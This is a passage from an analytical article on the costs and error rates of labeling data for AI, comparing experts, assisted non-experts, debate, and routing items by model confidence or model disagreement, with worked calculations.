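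At $77 an hour, a 50-minute review costs about $64. The paper gives no time for assisted reviews, so their cost could be lower or higher. CriticGPT drew 28 samples per answer to build its final review. If each had 310 tokens, about the average for a model-written review in its training data, the samples would cost about $1.50 even at the GPT-5.2 Pro prices used earlier. That would make the critic about 40 times cheaper.

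McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs in a review leads to better labels, where a label is a judgment such as "answer A is better". They tested this directly only once. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. The critic's comments made no significant difference.

The critic was more useful for checking labels that people had already set. It searched a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem and a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, that person lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so in 6% of cases. Some of the difference may come from raters accepting persuasive but wrong critiques, and there were no independent reference labels to rule that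 out.

### Sandwiching

Each study leaves out either the assisted non-expert or the expert. A sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, includes both, at least in principle. It uses a model that is better at the task than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts work with the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version of this comparison at Anthropic. They used two sets of questions: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per story question, far too little to read the story, but they could talk freely to a chatbot that had been given the text. The study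 used published figures for expert performance instead of testing experts.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted participants beat both the model and their own unassisted scores, but they still scored about 15 to 17 points below the experts. No developer of medical or legal tools would accept that gap as a match. The MMLU expert figure is also only the test makers' guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

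Some features of the design favored the assisted group. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which ordinary labelers don't. The researchers also removed the best of the five participants on each task, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. Including them would have violated the study's assumption that participants were worse than the model, but a developer who can find such people may not need the model. The results for the remaining participants come from four people per task and 100 questions per condition.

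The vendor paid at least $20 an hour, so an answer to a story question cost at least $1.67 if the participant used all five minutes, and four assisted votes cost at least $6.67. Paying one person to read the story properly, which takes about 20 minutes, would cost about the same, and that person could then answer other questions about it. For MMLU, the paper measures effort in turns of conversation, an average of 10.9 per question, so we can't calculate a cost in the same way.

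### Non-expert judges and debates

Letting two advisers argue against each other could help a non-expert more than an open conversation with one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used the QuALITY stories. The judge could not read the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judge short verified quotations. For comparison, other judges talked to a single consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The participants were 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team.

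| Who advised the judge | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The researchers estimate that the highest achievable score was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were flawed or arguable. Judges in human debates therefore scored about 8.5 points below that maximum. A debate session averaged about 1,000 words and quoted only 3.5% of the story. At 250 words a minute, a session takes 4 minutes to read, compared with 20 for the story.

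In a human debate, both debaters have to read the whole story and write their arguments, so a label takes the time of three people and costs more than paying one person to read the story and answer the question. Debate can save money only if AI systems do the arguing, and GPT-4 did not argue well. It repeated quotations it had already used and seldom answered its opponent.

The paper doesn't report judges' working minutes, but reading time gives a rough upper bound on how expensive a wrong answer can be before debate stops being worthwhile. At $20 an hour, reading a GPT-4 debate instead of the story would save about 16 minutes, or $5.33. If a reader of the story reached the 92.5% ceiling, a judge with GPT-4 debaters would make 14.5 more mistakes per hundred questions. The debate would then be the better choice only if a wrong answer cost less than about $37. The true threshold is lower because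 the judges also spent time writing comments.

In a third of the wrong decisions after human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides. Waiting for one more round would prevent some of these errors and add about a minute of reading.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Models have improved a lot since these experiments, and people have become better at using them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had language models with novices who had only ordinary internet access, on tests of biology knowledge and coding. Novices with only internet access averaged about 5% accuracy, while those with models averaged over 17%. The scores were 5.1% and 27.7% on a virology test, and 16.7% and 77.8% on one coding task. Novices with models often scored close to experts or higher.

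This comes closest to directly comparing assisted non-experts with experts, and the non-experts did as well as the experts on many of its tests. But a novice who matches an expert by answering 28% of questions correctly still gets most of them wrong, so a developer could not rely on either for labels. On the virology test, assistance removed about 23 wrong answers per hundred questions, so it was worth paying up to about 23 cents per question for assistance for every dollar that a wrong answer costs.

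Beck's Munich dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), covers tasks closer to ordinary labeling. In one project, models extracted carbon emission figures from company reports, and non-experts then settled questionable cases. This greatly reduced the work left for specialists but did not eliminate it. In another project, on satellite images, the savings were largest when the model also output an uncertainty estimate.

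More recent work also sets a higher standard for non-experts, because models now label well on their own. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that a model labeled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and came close to a senior researcher. Setting up the work took an interdisciplinary team, so it cost much more than the inference bill. All the human annotators were non-native speakers of English, which may have lowered their scores.

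Debate gave a similar result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges who watched AI systems debate disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time, while model judges given human personas were right as much as 78.5% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because in the model judges' best condition the debaters knew the judge's persona, and the debates shown to human judges were not tailored in this way. Even so, a developer now has to compare the assisted non-expert with a model judge as well as with an expert.

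### The argument for replacing experts

The case for using assisted non-experts instead of experts depends on four premises:

1. The assistant supplies the knowledge that the non-expert lacks.
2. The non-expert can tell good help from bad.
3. The remaining errors are no worse in kind than the expert's.
4. The wage gap is larger than the extra time the non-expert needs.

If all four are true, the assisted non-expert produces labels as good as the expert's for less money. The evidence is strong for some of the four and weak for others.

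There is good evidence that an AI assistant can supply knowledge that non-experts lack. Novices did several times better on biology tests when they used models, and exam takers using a mediocre 2022 chatbot gained 18 points. On specialist tasks the model can also lack the necessary knowledge, but this happens less often with each generation.

The weakest premise is that people can tell good help from bad. The best evidence on it comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

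People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but trailed the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment in the collection shows both patterns, with the same interface and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

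Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know more than the AI also know when to overrule it. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not tell which of the AI's verdicts to reject, so they made its results worse. This is a problem for replacing experts with assisted non-experts, because a non-expert needs help when she knows less than the assistant, and people in that position tend to do worse than the assistant alone.

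A simple calculation shows how good the non-expert has to be. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model is right with probability a. The person overturns a share x of its correct labels and a share y of its wrong ones. Her final accuracy is

a(1 − x) + (1 − a)y

This is higher than a only if

y/x > a/(1 − a)

To improve on a model that is right 73% of the time, a non-expert reviewer has to overturn wrong labels at more than 2.7 times the rate at which she overturns correct ones. The required ratio is 7.3 for a model that is right 88% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. Suppose she corrects half of the wrong labels and spoils 5% of the correct ones, a ratio of 10. She raises the 88% model's accuracy to 89.6% but lowers the 95% model's to 92.75%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct labels to spoil in the better model's output.

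Even the improvement to 89.6% may not be worth the cost. In the invented example, the person adds $3.00 to the cost of each label. With 1.6 fewer errors per hundred labels, each error avoided costs about $190, compared with $60 when she got 7% of items wrong.

The pattern in the 2024 review appeared again when the same researchers reviewed generative AI only. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found 420 eligible papers, in which teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. There had been some reason to expect improvement, since most AI systems in the 2024 review did not generate text and today's chatbots may explain themselves better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain in its studies from 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 review, crowd workers gained less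 from AI than other participants did, which matters to a developer who plans to hire them.

Only 54 of the update's experiments measured the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the eight outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with little human checking. A second AI found no incorrect figure in 30 sampled papers, but by the 3/q rule, this supports only the claim that fewer than 10% of papers contain one. The comparisons between groups of participants are exploratory, so the result about crowd workers could reflect the tasks they usually receive.

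Both reviews also describe averages, and Bowman and colleagues found an exception. On story questions, their participants did worse than the model on their own but scored ten points above it with its help. They asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story, or searched the story for a term it had mentioned. On exam questions, they asked about each answer separately and restarted the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. Non-experts seem to do well when they can check the model's help with skills they already have.

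In other settings, assisted non-experts are easily misled. Dishonest human consultants fooled debate judges 40% of the time. *Invisible Saboteurs*, a 2025 study of novices using chatbots for machine learning problems, argues that novices struggle to ask good questions, pick out relevant advice and verify the answers. The study is mainly about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with the user. Bowman's participants also noticed this, as the chatbot sometimes adopted a user's misunderstanding of a question.

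Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in these cases. With the chatbot, average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy reached only 75%. When the group vote was at its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on story questions, so a developer who kept only those labels would still get more than one in ten wrong.

Assistance can make different people's errors more alike, so voting helps less. On the exam questions, a vote among four unassisted people raised accuracy by about nine points, but a vote among four assisted people raised it by less than three. On the story questions, the assisted vote raised accuracy by nine points. A likely reason is that a wrong fact from the chatbot misled several people at once on the exam, whereas each person could look for evidence in the stories. Four people and 100 questions are too few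 to be sure.

McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases from labels and add consistent new ones. The way the interface collects corrections can add to the problem. In an experiment by Beck, annotators were less likely to correct a draft if they had to supply the right value when reporting an error. Annotators who were skeptical of AI corrected the drafts more accurately.

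None of these studies measured whether assisted non-experts miss more dangerous items than experts do. The medication study comes closest, since its unassisted non-experts mostly erred by leaving things out. An omission is hard for the next reader to notice because nothing on the page marks it.

By the earlier ratios, using non-experts saves money comfortably when the expert is a doctor, who costs 2.6 times as much per hour as a generalist, but barely when the expert is a low-paid lawyer. The medically trained non-experts took only 15% longer than the experts without help. Assistance can slow people down, as it did for the crowd workers of Schroeder and colleagues, but seldom by a factor of 2.6. The larger risk to the saving is the expert time that a developer still needs to set reference labels and check for errors.

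Better assistants also make the first premise more secure but the second harder to satisfy, because the non-expert has to be a better judge to improve on the model. The assisted non-expert is the right choice only if her accuracy is close enough to the expert's and far enough above the model's to justify her wage. In the bird experiment, people with AI made 17 fewer errors per hundred labels than the AI alone. If adding a person costs $3.00 per label, it is worthwhile when a wrong label costs more than about $18. For the hotel reviews, adding a person would not be worthwhile however much a wrong label cost.

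### What a person adds to an equally accurate model

If a person working with the model is only as accurate as the model alone, she doesn't reduce the number of errors, though she could still improve the mix of errors. Teams of people and CriticGPT found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, which could matter a great deal to a programmer who has to investigate every report. At $64 per review, a contractor who removed one invented problem from every fifth review would cost $320 for each one removed. A false bug report rarely costs that much, but a false accusation in a legal or medical review might.

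Sometimes a person has to make the final decision for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in such cases the useful question is whether AI improves the person's work, since the AI can't work alone. The person's wage is then part of the cost of being allowed to use the label, and the developer should not expect improved accuracy to justify the expense.

In the invented example, an assisted non-expert costs $3,000 more than the model for 1,000 items, enough to pay for 150 labels from an unassisted expert at $20 each. If the non-expert would mostly approve what the model wrote, the expert labels are the better purchase, because they show how often the model is wrong and on which kinds of items. DeepMind tested whether assisted raters could improve the labels that a model was least sure of, which suggests using the expert on those items.

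## Sending items to models, assisted raters or experts by confidence

Routing items by confidence saves money by paying for human work only where the model is likely to be wrong. The model labels every item, the developer keeps the labels with confidence above a chosen threshold, and people label the rest.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-3 labeled the items and people relabeled only those with the lowest confidence. Wang and colleagues reported that this cut costs by 50% to 96%. The range is wide partly because the saving depends on how many items people relabel, which differs from task to task.

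### Cost and error at a given threshold

Write T for the threshold, s for the share of items at or below it, m for the cost of running the model on an item, and h for the cost of a human label, including any repeated votes. The cost per label is

C(T) = m + s·h

The wrong labels come partly from the model and partly from people:

E(T) = (1 − s)·eₖ + s·eₕ

Here eₖ is the model's error rate on the items above the threshold, and eₕ is people's error rate on the items they receive. A higher threshold sends more items to people and usually changes both error rates.

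Now compare this with using the model for everything. Let eₘ be the error rate the model would have on the items that go to people. Routing adds s·h to the cost of a label and removes s(eₘ − eₕ) errors, so the break-even error price is

L = h / (eₘ − eₕ)

The share s cancels out. Routing is worthwhile only if people are more accurate than the model on the items they receive, by enough to cover the cost of their labels. Which is more accurate on the whole batch doesn't matter. If people are no better than the model on the items they receive, the developer pays for human labels that don't reduce errors.

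The same reasoning gives the best threshold. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, it is wrong on a share 1 − p of the items to which it gives confidence p. Sending those items to people is worthwhile when L(1 − p − eₕ) is larger than h, which means

p < 1 − eₕ − h/L

Suppose an expert gets 10% of such items wrong and charges $20 per label. If a wrong label costs $1,000, the expert should label every item on which the model's confidence is below 0.88. If a wrong label costs $100, the threshold drops to 0.70. With two possible labels, the model's confidence never falls below 0.5, so no item is worth sending to the expert if a wrong label costs less than $50.

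In the earlier invented example, the model got 12% of items wrong. Suppose it is wrong on 40% of the fifth of items it is least confident about and on 5% of the rest. The expert, who gets 4% of all items wrong, gets 10% of that harder fifth wrong. Sending that fifth to the expert costs $0.30 + 0.2 × $20, or $4.30 per label, and leaves 6% of labels wrong.

| Protocol | Cost per label | Residual error | Lowest total cost when a wrong label costs |
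|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $0.30 | 12% | Under $60 |
| Assisted non-expert on everything | $3.30 | 7% | $60 to $100 |
| Model, with the expert on the least confident fifth | $4.30 | 6% | $100 to $785 |
| Expert on everything | $20.00 | 4% | Over $785 |

Routing is now the best choice over most of the range where the assisted non-expert used to be. But the calculation assumes the expert spends the usual ten minutes on each item, and items that confuse a model may also take a person longer. If they take 15 minutes, routing costs $6.30 per label and is the best choice only between $300 and $685.

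### DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

Jain and colleagues tested routing with real raters on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their fact-checking model was much more accurate overall than the Prolific workers, even when the workers voted. About 15% of the sentences (280) fell at or below the confidence threshold of 0.62.

| Protocol | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One unassisted rater | 75.1% |
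| Majority vote of unassisted raters | 80.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with an unassisted vote on the 280 sentences | 89.3% |
| Model, with a vote of raters who saw evidence on the 280 sentences | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the unassisted vote 71.3%, so using the vote there removed about 30 errors. The same raters would have added errors if they had labeled every sentence, because their vote was less accurate than the model overall. An appendix to the paper gives the vote's accuracy on all sentences as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but both figures are below the model's.

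Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold after seeing how each threshold performed on these same sentences, so the routed figures are probably a little too high. The benefit doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62, since routing at a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone.

The first group of raters, who had no assistance, completed 25.2 ratings an hour, and the analysis used about 5.5 ratings per sentence. At that rate, labeling all 1,918 sentences would take about 419 hours, and labeling only the 280 would take about 61. The experiment took nearly 800 hours because the researchers collected more ratings than they analyzed. But 25.2 is an average over easy and hard sentences. When raters worked only on sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or lower, and saw the evidence the model had found, they completed 14.8 ratings an hour.

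| Work | Ratings per hour | Rater time |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences, unassisted | 25.2 | 419 hours |
| The 280 sentences, if raters kept that pace | 25.2 | 61 hours |
| The 280 sentences, with evidence, at the measured pace | 14.8 | 104 hours |

The estimate of 61 hours is therefore too low. The slowdown probably comes partly from harder sentences and partly from the assistance, since every form of assistance in the experiment increased the time per sentence. Even so, 104 hours is a quarter of the time needed to label everything.

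Jain and colleagues don't report what they paid raters. At the $16 an hour that Hakimi and colleagues paid on Prolific, 5.5 ratings with evidence would cost about $5.95 per sentence. The vote with evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, 24 points better than the model, so routing was worthwhile if a wrong label cost more than about $25. For the unassisted vote, the threshold is $32 at the fast pace and $55 at the slow one. Raters took longer per rating with evidence, but their votes removed more errors per dollar.

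The model also has to label every sentence before the developer can route any of them. At 50 runs per sentence, that is 95,900 runs, about a third of which failed the format check. At the two earlier prices for 50 runs, the total is either about $48 or about $6,900, before any search fees. Rater time for the 280 sentences costs about $1,700, so inference could be a small part of the total cost or most of it.

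The best routed protocol left about 167 errors, and about 125 of them were in the 1,638 sentences that the model labeled confidently and no rater reviewed. Even perfect raters would have raised the overall accuracy only to 93.5%. A higher threshold would have sent raters more of the model's mistakes, but above a confidence of roughly 0.75 these raters made more errors than the model did.

### What to show the people who get the hard items

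A model's verdict is least reliable on the items that the developer sends to people. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of raters, one without assistance and nine that saw different parts of the model's output. The figures below are for individual ratings on the 280 sentences.

| What the rater saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
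| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper does not state the 45%, but it follows from the other figures in the row. Raters who saw the model's verdicts over-relied on them, following them whether they were right or wrong, so they gained little overall. Quotations without a verdict helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. They were the only one of the nine forms of assistance to improve overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

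Another group saw two sets of output, one with the case for the sentence being accurate and one with the case against. These raters were 64.9% accurate, slightly worse than unassisted raters. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it. When unassisted raters were offered a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, their accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 67.3% without the bonus. That difference could be chance, and raters offered the bonus took longer over each sentence.

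The gain from evidence largely disappeared in a third round. Unassisted individual raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set, apparently through practice on this and similar tasks. On the 280 sentences they reached 74.1%, slightly better than the earlier raters had done with evidence. Routing to these unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy overall, and showing them the evidence gave 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 88.9%.

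This also casts some doubt on the earlier improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The raters who saw evidence could have taken part in previous rounds, while the unassisted votes came from the first round, so practice may explain some of the two-point gain. A developer with a stable group of raters should therefore repeat the comparison every few months, because a tool that helps beginners may only slow them down once they have experience.

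### A guaranteed limit on errors

If a developer tries many thresholds on a small sample and keeps the cheapest one with an error rate under 5%, that threshold will often have met the limit by chance, and its true error rate may well be above 5%. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that adds a safety margin. They found that an earlier method, which chose thresholds from a sample without a margin, exceeded the error limit.

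HyPAC divides the items among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person. It works as follows:

1. Calculate an uncertainty score for each item, for example one minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its answer.
2. Choose two thresholds on that score. The fast model labels the items below the lower threshold, the reasoning model labels those between the two, and a person labels those above the upper threshold.
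3. Draw a random calibration sample from the batch and buy human labels for most of it.
4. For every possible pair of thresholds, calculate the error rate that the pair would have had on the sample, and add a margin.
5. Keep the pairs for which this sum is within the error limit, and use the cheapest of them.

With n calibration labels and an estimated error rate R, the simplest version of the sum in step 4 is

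R + 1.645·σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the sample. If 9 of 300 labels are wrong, the estimate is 3% and the sum is about 4.6%, so the pair meets a 5% limit. With 10 wrong labels the sum is just over 5%, and the pair fails. The developer gets a guarantee that, in at least 95% of such samples, the chosen thresholds will have a true error rate of 5% or less.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

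| Test set | Reasoning model alone | Average error with HyPAC | Cost saving compared with experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.6% right | 4.1% | 49.4% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | 89.0% right | 4.5% | 46.1% |
| MATH-L5 (hard mathematics) | 94.7% right | 4.2% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.0% right | 4.0% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 97.6% right | 3.3% | 86.5% |

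The 78.5% saving that the paper highlights is for one of these sets. The reasoning model alone was wrong on only 4% of that set, so people were needed mainly to prove that the error rate was below 5%, rather than to reduce it. A 4% error rate on 300 calibration items is too close to 5% to pass the test.

Zeng and colleagues measured savings in tokens and counted an expert label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allowed the models to write. At the API price they quote for one of their larger models, that many tokens cost about 0.2 yuan, or three US cents. A real expert costs hundreds of times more. At a real expert's price, the models would add almost nothing to the total cost, and the saving would be close to the share of items that never reach the expert, which is somewhat more than 78.5%.

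However, the figure leaves out the calibration labels. For MATH-500, the researchers used 300 of the 500 problems for calibration and labeled about 270 of them to route the remaining 200. If labeling those 200 costs as much as 43 expert labels, the whole job costs 313 expert labels instead of 500, a saving of 37%. With the same calibration sample, the saving on a batch of 10,000 items would be about 76%.

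The guarantee assumes that every human label is correct. In the invented example, an expert who gets 10% of the routed fifth wrong adds two percentage points of error that the guarantee does not cover. The calibration items must also be a random sample of the same batch, and the reasoning model must be at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty. The simple formula is only approximate in small samples, and Zeng and colleagues occasionally saw it fail to stay within the limit. They offer stricter formulas that hold for any sample size but save less.

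Even when all the assumptions hold, the 5% is an average over the batch, so it does not limit the share of dangerous answers that the protocol misses.

### When the items change

Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when the batch no longer resembles the calibration sample by setting the thresholds on ordinary photographs and then labeling artificially brightened ones. The error rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%, but the cost saving fell from 41% with slight brightening to 21% with the strongest. The models' uncertainty presumably rose as the pictures got harder to recognize, so more of them went to the expert.

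A worse outcome is possible if the model does badly on some kind of item while its confidence stays high. The developer then keeps the wrong labels, and the cost doesn't reveal the errors. In September, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) reported a clear case of this in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, on 18 tasks with 7,977 items in total. Jev picks a label from a fixed list instead of writing text, and returns a probability for every option along with a confidence.

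On the median task, Jev's labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right only 81.5% of the time, and accuracy varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Accuracy of labels with confidence of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Figurative language | 97.5% |
| Features of Indian English | 92.2% |
| Changes in a word's meaning | 90.9% |
| Power relations on Wikipedia | 64.4% |
| Predicting toxic conversations | 61.1% |
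| Empathy in peer-support conversations | 38.3% |

On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9. Of every 1,000 items, a developer with a threshold of 0.9 would keep Jev's labels for 780 and send 220 to people. About 480 of the 780 labels would be wrong. The confident labels were barely more accurate than Jev's labels for the whole task, which were right 37.1% of the time, so the confidence gave almost no information about which labels were right.

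Sending the uncertain items to a stronger model wouldn't have worked for this task. None of the 19 language models in the comparison scored above 31.4 on a measure that weights every category equally, where random guessing scores 33.3. A classifier that other researchers trained on labeled examples scored 71.6, so the texts contain the information needed to label them, and the language models probably applied the wrong meanings to the labels.

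The researchers also could not predict where the confidence would be poorly calibrated. They preregistered the hypothesis that Jev would be badly calibrated on Indian English, because annotation models usually do worst on dialects, but it was better calibrated there than any other model they tested.

Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking a small set of reference labels for every kind of judgment before trusting a threshold. Twenty labels can be enough to detect a failure as large as the empathy one. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 12 or fewer of 20 items right less than once in a thousand tries, whereas a model that is right 38% of the time would almost always do so. At the earlier price of $40 per reference label, the check costs $800. Telling whether confident labels are 90% or 85% accurate takes hundreds of reference labels.

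The choice of model also affects how well routing works. Ibrahim and Zaki measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The median across tasks was 0.157 for Jev and 0.066 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 after its answer. Opus 5 cost $6.08 per 1,000 items and Jev about 3 cents. If the uncertain items go to people, that difference is small compared with the cost of human review, and a developer would usually do better to pay for the more reliable confidence scores.

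Ibrahim and Zaki passed Jev's uncertain items to other language models rather than to people, which reduced inference costs. With a threshold of 0.8, Jev combined with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 67.4% of the time on the median task, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much. Both accuracy figures are well below what most buyers of labels would accept.

### Disagreement between models

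A developer who doesn't trust a model's confidence can run two different models and send people only the items on which the models disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both models are wrong is the product of their error rates.

Yi used this method to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, which list each doctor's name, address and consultation hours. On a test page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 8.7% of the words wrong and Qwen3-VL about 4.4%. If the same rates hold for whole fields and the models' errors are independent, both would be wrong on fewer than 0.4% of fields. Yi accepted every field on which the two models agreed, and a person who could see the page settled the others. A second pair of models and a second person did the same work separately, and a final reviewer compared the two results.

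The finished dataset has 13,595 fields. The two pairs of models agreed on 87.6% and 85.6% of them, so the first person reviewed 1,601 fields and the second 1,857. The final reviewer handled 991. That makes 4,449 reviews, or about one for every three fields, and most meant choosing between two readings, which takes less effort than typing an entry.

These agreement rates were measured after Yi dropped 150 of the 210 sampled columns of text, largely because the models disagreed too often on them or the layout was unusual. Before this selection, the two pairs agreed on 79.7% and 75.1% of the fields. A developer who needs a label for every item cannot drop the hard ones and should budget with these lower rates.

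Yi also checked 60 of the fields that the models had agreed on and found no errors. By the 3/q rule, that supports only the claim that fewer than 5% of the agreed fields are wrong. Two errors remained on the test page after all the checks. In one, both Claude and Qwen read a hyphen at the end of a printed line as an extra letter in a name. Nobody in the first group reviewed the name because the two models agreed. In the second group the models disagreed, but the person chose the same wrong spelling. The other error came from a faint accent that almost every reader took for a speck of dirt.

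Such shared mistakes are more dangerous for ordinary labels than for names. Two models that misread a name will often misread it differently, but if there are only two possible labels, two wrong models always agree. Let e₁ and e₂ be the models' error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

For two models that are each wrong 12% of the time, the results are:

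| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which the models disagree | 21% | 11% |
| All items on which both models are wrong | 1.4% | 6.7% |

The correlated pair of models disagrees half as often, so it needs half as much human work, but it leaves almost five times as many errors even if the person never makes a mistake. A high rate of agreement can therefore mean that both models are good or that they make similar mistakes, and only a check of the items where they agree can show which is true.

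The 50 runs in DeepMind's experiment are an extreme case because they all share one model's weaknesses, which may explain some of the 125 confident mistakes. Two models from different companies probably share fewer weaknesses, although they learn from much of the same text.

Disagreement also selects items that are hard for people, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found with specialists, so one expert's label may not settle such an item. If settling it takes three experts, h triples. The break-even error price also triples unless the experts' vote is much more accurate than a single label.

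### Training a separate model to choose

Confidence and disagreement both come from the models that do the labeling. A developer with enough labeled examples can instead train another model to predict which labeler will get an item right. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, in *The Differential Reasoning Router*. The task was to decide whether a photograph could serve as a product's main image under 11 rules. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with and without reasoning.

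The model was right on 68.0% of the 1,405 test items without reasoning and on 69.3% with it. At least one of the two settings was right on 79.1%, so both failed on about a fifth. A router that can only move items from the setting without reasoning to the one with it can't fix those. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained a small network on 6,550 labeled examples to predict whether each setting would succeed, and sent items to people when both seemed likely to fail.

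| Protocol | Accuracy | Items sent to people | Saving in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on every item | 69.3% | None | None |
| Routing by the models' stated confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| Routing by the trained network | 82.8% | 21.7% | 66.2% |

Lyu and colleagues counted every item that went to a person as correct. For the trained network, those items account for 21.7 of the 82.8 points of accuracy, so the labels from a model were right only about 78% of the time.

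The trained network's advantage is that it saves more on tokens, but the researchers left human labor out of that figure. If a reasoning call costs one cent and a 30-second review at $16 an hour costs about 13 cents, the trained network saves 11 cents more on tokens per hundred items than routing by confidence, but spends about 23 cents more on reviews. Its accuracy is also within the margin of error of the simpler method's. When human review costs much more than a model call, the number of items sent to people matters more than which model handles the rest.

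Preference labels need a somewhat different approach, because there may be no correct answer to compare a label with and the developer's goal is a good reward model. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected both human and AI preferences for about 10,000 pairs of answers. They then trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of the two, and used its predictions to choose which pairs should get human labels.

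The resulting mixtures produced better reward models than human labels alone or AI labels alone. Human labels were most useful for prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex aims. A confidence threshold could easily miss these prompts, because it sends people the most uncertain items whether or not human labels for those items would improve the reward model.

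## When the aim is an accurate score, not accurate labels

Routing improves individual labels, but an evaluation often needs only one number, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are wrong. A model can mislabel many answers and still help estimate that number, as long as the developer knows how far off the model's average is. A small random sample of expert labels can show this.

### Correcting the average

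Suppose a model labels thousands of a chatbot's answers and marks 46% of them as wrong. Experts and the model then both label a random sample of similar answers, and the model's error rate for the chatbot is 6 percentage points higher than the experts'. The developer subtracts 6 from 46 and reports an error rate of 40%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. Write f for the model's label on an answer (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and y for the expert's. The model labels N answers, and both the model and an expert label n others. The estimate is

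(average of f over the N answers) − (average of f − y over the n answers)

The second average measures how much the model overstates the error rate. Subtracting it removes the model's bias, however large, so over many random samples the estimate averages to the score experts would give. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

The two averages come from separate answers, so their variances add up:

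s²/N + d²/n

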